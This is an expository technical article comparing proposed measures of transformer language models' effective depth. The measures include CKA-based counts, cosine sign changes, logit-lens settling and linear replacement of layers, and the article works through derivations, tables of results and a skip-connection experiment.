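Researchers have proposed several ways to count a model's "effective depth", and the results differ widely. Gahtan and colleagues obtain 1.47 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. On the same set of maths problems, three measures that Hu and colleagues define give 47, 59 and 61 for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The measures count different things, and some give low values whenever updates are small, whatever the layers compute.

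### Comparing every layer with every other

Gahtan and colleagues ask how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. They compare layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works as follows:

1. Run 10,000 passages of web text through the model. At each layer, average the stream over the tokens of each passage, which gives one vector per passage. Subtract the mean of these vectors.
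2. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between every two passages. The table records which passages the layer treats as similar.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the tables of two layers.

If $K^i_{pq}$ is the dot product of passages $p$ and $q$ at layer $i$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{p,q} K^i_{pq} K^j_{pq}}{\lVert K^i \rVert \, \lVert K^j \rVert}$$

CKA is 1 if two layers arrange the passages in the same way, even if one layer has rotated or rescaled all the vectors. For example, suppose the stream has two entries and is $(a, 0)$ for a passage. A layer then copies the first entry into the second, giving $(a, a)$. The update $(0, a)$ is orthogonal to the stream and just as long, but CKA is exactly 1 because the passages are still arranged in the same way.

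The formula for effective depth comes from statistics, where it estimates how many independent observations a correlated series is worth. Gahtan and colleagues apply it to the average CKA at each distance between layers, which simplifies to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{CKA}(i,j)}$$

This is one divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself. It equals 1 if all layers arrange the passages identically and $L$ if every pair of different layers has a CKA of 0.

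### Why 32 busy layers score less than 2

Suppose that every layer adds an update of the same size and that the updates are statistically unrelated, so that knowing one says nothing about another. Ignore the embedding. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a single update, the stream after $i$ layers has covariance $i\Sigma$. What it shares with the stream after a later layer $j$ is the first $i$ updates, so

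$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j) = \frac{i^2}{i \cdot j} = \frac{i}{j}$$

With four layers, the six pairs have values of 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, which add up to 3. Each pair counts twice, and the four comparisons of a layer with itself add 4, for a total of 10. $D_{\text{eff}}$ is 16/10, or 1.6. In general, the pairs of layer $j$ with earlier layers add up to $(j-1)/2$, so the full sum is $L(L+1)/2$ and

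$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.98 for 80. Every layer in this example writes an equal amount of new content, so a value near 2 does not mean that only two layers contribute. Dividing by the number of layers gives 6 percent for 32 layers and 2.5 percent for 80, which looks even worse, but this fraction falls with depth by construction.

Including a long starting vector lowers the value further. In a simulation with 32 layers, Gahtan and colleagues got a value of about 1.1 when each update was a tenth as long as the starting vector.

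However, $D_{\text{eff}}$ can exceed the reference value if unrelated updates grow with depth, because later updates can then overwrite the arrangement that earlier ones produced. In a 48-layer model whose stream grows by 4.5 percent per layer, as in much of GPT2-XL, CKA between two layers would fall by a factor of $1.045^2$ with each additional layer between them, and $D_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 2.8.

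### Sixteen models

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models, and fifteen were 21 to 44 percent below the reference. The gaps were similar within most model families. They also measured several of the same architectures with random weights. The table converts their results to numbers of layers.

| Model | Layers | Reference | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
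| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

A network with random weights scores about the same as a trained one, even though it can't predict text. Training raises the value in some models and lowers it in others, so $D_{\text{eff}}$ mostly reflects the geometry of the stream rather than what the layers have learned. The random networks probably fall below the reference because random matrices roughly preserve the distances between vectors. A random layer's update therefore arranges the passages much as its input did, so the layers' updates are related even though they point in different directions.

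Checkpoints from training support this reading. OLMo-2-13B stayed 40 to 43 percent below the reference from initialisation to 5 trillion training tokens, although all of its learning took place over that period. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap shrank from 44 percent after 2 billion tokens to 26 percent after 300 billion.

Gemma-3-12B was the one exception, with a value of 2.30 against a reference of 1.96, but it fits the pattern of the other models after correcting for massive activations. Gemma-3-27B behaved similarly. The architecture alone doesn't seem to cause this, because a Gemma-3-4B with random weights was 44 percent below the reference, and small Gemma models trained briefly from scratch were about 41 percent below it.

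### Correlated updates

To find out why most models fall below the reference, Gahtan and colleagues replaced its assumptions with measured quantities, one at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose measured value is about 1.5, the expected values were:

| What the calculation assumes | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Unrelated updates of equal size | 1.94 |
| Unrelated updates of the measured sizes | 2.5 |
| The same, plus the starting vector | 2.5 |
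| The same, with the measured similarity between updates | 1.06 |

Correlation between updates therefore explains the low value, not unequal updates or the starting vector. The pattern was the same in all sixteen models. The result of the last calculation was always too low, because it keeps only the average similarity at each distance between layers, and real streams are more varied than that.

One can also apply the formula to the updates themselves, which don't accumulate. In principle, unrelated updates would score close to the number of layers. In a simulation with 32 layers they scored about 8, because chance similarities between the finite samples lowered the result. The updates in six real models scored only 1.3 to 2.1, which is better evidence that layers do related things than the low value for the stream.

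High CKA similarity between layers is compatible with the large angles that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found between neighbouring updates. CKA ignores rotations, so two layers can write in different directions and still separate the passages in the same way. Averaging over up to 512 tokens probably raises the similarity too, because an average keeps what a passage is generally about and cancels much of what a layer does at individual tokens.

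$D_{\text{eff}}$ works badly as a way to choose which layers to remove, though Gahtan and colleagues don't propose it for that. When they used Block Influence to choose two layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8. When they chose the layers by how much removing each one changed $D_{\text{eff}}$, perplexity rose to 662.

### Weakening the skip connection

If the skip connection keeps $D_{\text{eff}}$ low, weakening it should raise the value. Gahtan and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer model that learned to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They multiplied the old stream by a constant $\gamma$ before each addition:

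$$\hat h_l = \gamma h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \gamma \hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

The table gives averages over two or three training runs after 5,000 steps.

| $\gamma$ | $D_{\text{eff}}$ | Update / stream | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.82 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 3.22 | 1.25 | 3.35 |

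The ordinary model's loss of 3.46 is misleading because the model had memorised the training text by then. Its best loss was 1.56, after 1,500 steps. The models with $\gamma$ of 0.5 or less, including the one with the highest effective depth in the experiment, never learned more than how common each character is, which gives a loss of about 3.35.

The failures are unsurprising because twelve layers apply $\gamma$ 24 times. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the skip path carries less than a ten-millionth of the original signal to the end, and gradients shrink in the same way. $D_{\text{eff}}$ was already higher in these models at the start of training, so the weaker skip connection raised it directly rather than by preventing the models from learning.

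With $\gamma = 0.75$, the relative update size was two and a half times that of the ordinary model, but $D_{\text{eff}}$ did not rise. Part of the increase in relative update size presumably comes from the old stream shrinking. Larger updates therefore don't guarantee more distinct states. The experiment used only one very small model and one text, so it doesn't show that language models in general need a low $D_{\text{eff}}$ to train well.

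### Where the updates or predictions change

Hu and colleagues look for a layer that separates building features from refining the prediction. They propose three ways to find it:

- Cosine: the layer at which the average cosine between update and stream turns from negative to positive.
- Divergence: the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
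- Overlap: the first layer at which the logit lens shares more than 30 percent of its top five tokens with the final prediction.

They applied these definitions to twelve Qwen2.5 models. The next table shows the results as a share of all layers, averaged over three versions of each size and three test sets.

| Model size | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 64% | 82% | 86% |
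| 7B | 28 | 62% | 89% | 92% |
| 14B | 48 | 63% | 87% | 95% |
| 32B | 64 | 70% | 92% | 95% |

The 82 percent figure excludes one result. In a 1.5B reasoning model, the divergence fell to half its maximum by 7 percent of the depth on grade-school maths, but only by 89 percent on competition maths. A single very high divergence at the first layer could explain the early drop, because it would raise the maximum against which later layers are measured.

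Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more effective layers, but that these make up about the same share of all layers. The cosine results fit this fairly well, but both logit lens measures rise with model size. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers, so the difference between them can't be due to depth.

Reasoning training made little difference. Averaged over all sizes and tests, the cosine changed sign at 64 percent of the depth in models that DeepSeek trained on long chains of thought, 62 percent in the base models and 68 percent in the models trained to follow instructions. Task difficulty had a small effect at most. Between everyday sentence completion and competition maths, the average depth rose from 62 to 66 percent for the cosine and from 86 to 89 percent for the divergence, but fell from 93 to 92 percent for the overlap.

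The measures all indicate that these factors matter little, but they give different estimates of how much depth the models use. If effective depth ends where the divergence halves, the 32B models use 92 percent of their layers, which hardly supports the paper's conclusion that models underuse their depth. That conclusion depends on the cosine and on Hu and colleagues' layer-skipping experiments.

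The gap between the measures is even larger in newer models. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) applied the same definitions to models acting as agents. One model effectively used 40 to 42 percent of its depth by the cosine measure and 94 to 98 percent by the overlap measure. For Minimax-M2, the cosine measure gave 26 to 47 percent depending on the kind of task, while the overlap measure always gave 100 percent.

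One reason for the gap may be that an answer can appear well before the full distribution settles. In Curth and colleagues' tests on family stories, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two thirds of the way through every model, close to where the cosine changes sign in Qwen2.5. Almost all models spread probability back over other tokens in the last layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens at a middle layer was right on up to half of the longest stories, but the final prediction was right on only 10 percent, often because the model printed a blank line to fill in instead. A measure of distance from the final prediction counts such changes as progress.

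The count also depends on the threshold. Suppose each layer of a 64-layer model adds an update of the same length, orthogonal to all the others, and ignore the embedding. The cosine between the stream after layer $l$ and the final stream is then $\sqrt{l/64}$, which is 0.71 at layer 32, 0.87 at layer 48 and 0.97 at layer 60. The stream approaches its final direction even though the layers behave the same way throughout. A cosine threshold would still mark some layer as the cutoff, and a higher threshold would mark a later one.

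### Tokens settle at different depths

An average over tokens can also hide large differences between them. In five Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that the logit lens prediction settles at a later layer for rare tokens than for common ones. The difference grows from 0.4 layers in Pythia-70M to 7 in Pythia-1.4B. The tuned lens, which corrects for changes in coordinates between layers, gives a similar difference, so the logit lens's poor fit in early layers doesn't explain it. A text with more rare words could therefore appear to need more depth even if it is no harder to reason about.

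In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tokens in an answer for which the model's prediction settles only in the last 15 percent of the layers. Predictions of function words tended to settle early, while those of results after an equals sign settled late. They sorted each model's answers into five groups by this share and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between share and accuracy averaged 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and test. A correlation over five points is very noisy, but 30 of the 32 were positive. Longer answers tended to be less accurate.

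This suggests that averaging settling depth over all tokens hides information about reasoning. Curth and colleagues criticize the finding that depth doesn't vary with difficulty for the same reason, and add that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty only loosely. But the per-token measure also has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues count a token as settled the first time the lens prediction comes close to the final one, even if it later moves away. The relation to accuracy was also weaker when they required a closer match.

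### Counting layers that a linear map can't replace

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* counts a layer as effective if replacing it with a linear map raises the loss by more than 10 percent. By this standard, 12 of 12 layers were effective in the shallowest model, 13 of 16 and 15 of 24 in the next two, and 18 of 32 in the deepest. Twenty extra layers thus added six effective ones, and perplexity fell from 13.72 to 13.47. (The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares than its table, from which these numbers come.)

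A 10 percent rise in loss is a high threshold. At a perplexity of 13.47 the loss is 2.6, so a layer counts only if replacing it raises perplexity by about 30 percent. None of the MLPs that Balogh replaced in GPT-2 Medium would count, since the largest increase in perplexity was 12 percent. A small update also makes a layer less likely to count, just as it raises the linearity score.

Wang and colleagues define effective computational depth without counting layers, as how much a model gains from additional layers when its size stays the same. The comparison is complicated because deeper models of the same size are narrower, so they need fewer weights for their vocabulary tables and have more left for their layers (345 million instead of 284 million at the extremes). When the researchers fixed the number of weights in the layers at 300 million, models with hyper-connections or attention residuals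 still improved with depth.

They also found that the learning rate strongly affects how similar the streams at different layers are. Differences in $D_{\text{eff}}$ between model families may therefore partly reflect training settings.

The last table compares these measures with Csordás and colleagues' depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens.

| Measure | What it counts | What small updates alone would yield | What it cannot show |
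|---|---|---|---|
| $D_{\text{eff}}$ (Gahtan and colleagues) | Distinct ways in which the stream arranges passages | Between 1 and 2 if updates are unrelated and equally large | Which layers matter, or changes that only rotate the stream |
| Cosine sign change (Hu and colleagues) | Layers before updates begin to strengthen the stream | No fixed value; with random updates, the sign is a matter of chance | Whether the remaining layers affect the output |
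| Logit lens settling (Hu and colleagues) | Layers before the readout resembles the final prediction | A gradual approach, with the threshold deciding the layer | Whether earlier layers hold the answer in another form |
| Depth score (Csordás and colleagues) | The average position of layers that affect later tokens | No fixed value; the last layers count little because few attention sublayers follow them | Work that matters only for the current token |
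| Linear replacement (*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*) | Layers whose non-linear part the model needs | A low count, because copying the stream is nearly enough | Whether the linear part matters, or what happens when several layers change |
| Gain from added layers (Wang and colleagues) | How much a design benefits from more layers at equal size | No fixed value | Which layers of a given model do the work |
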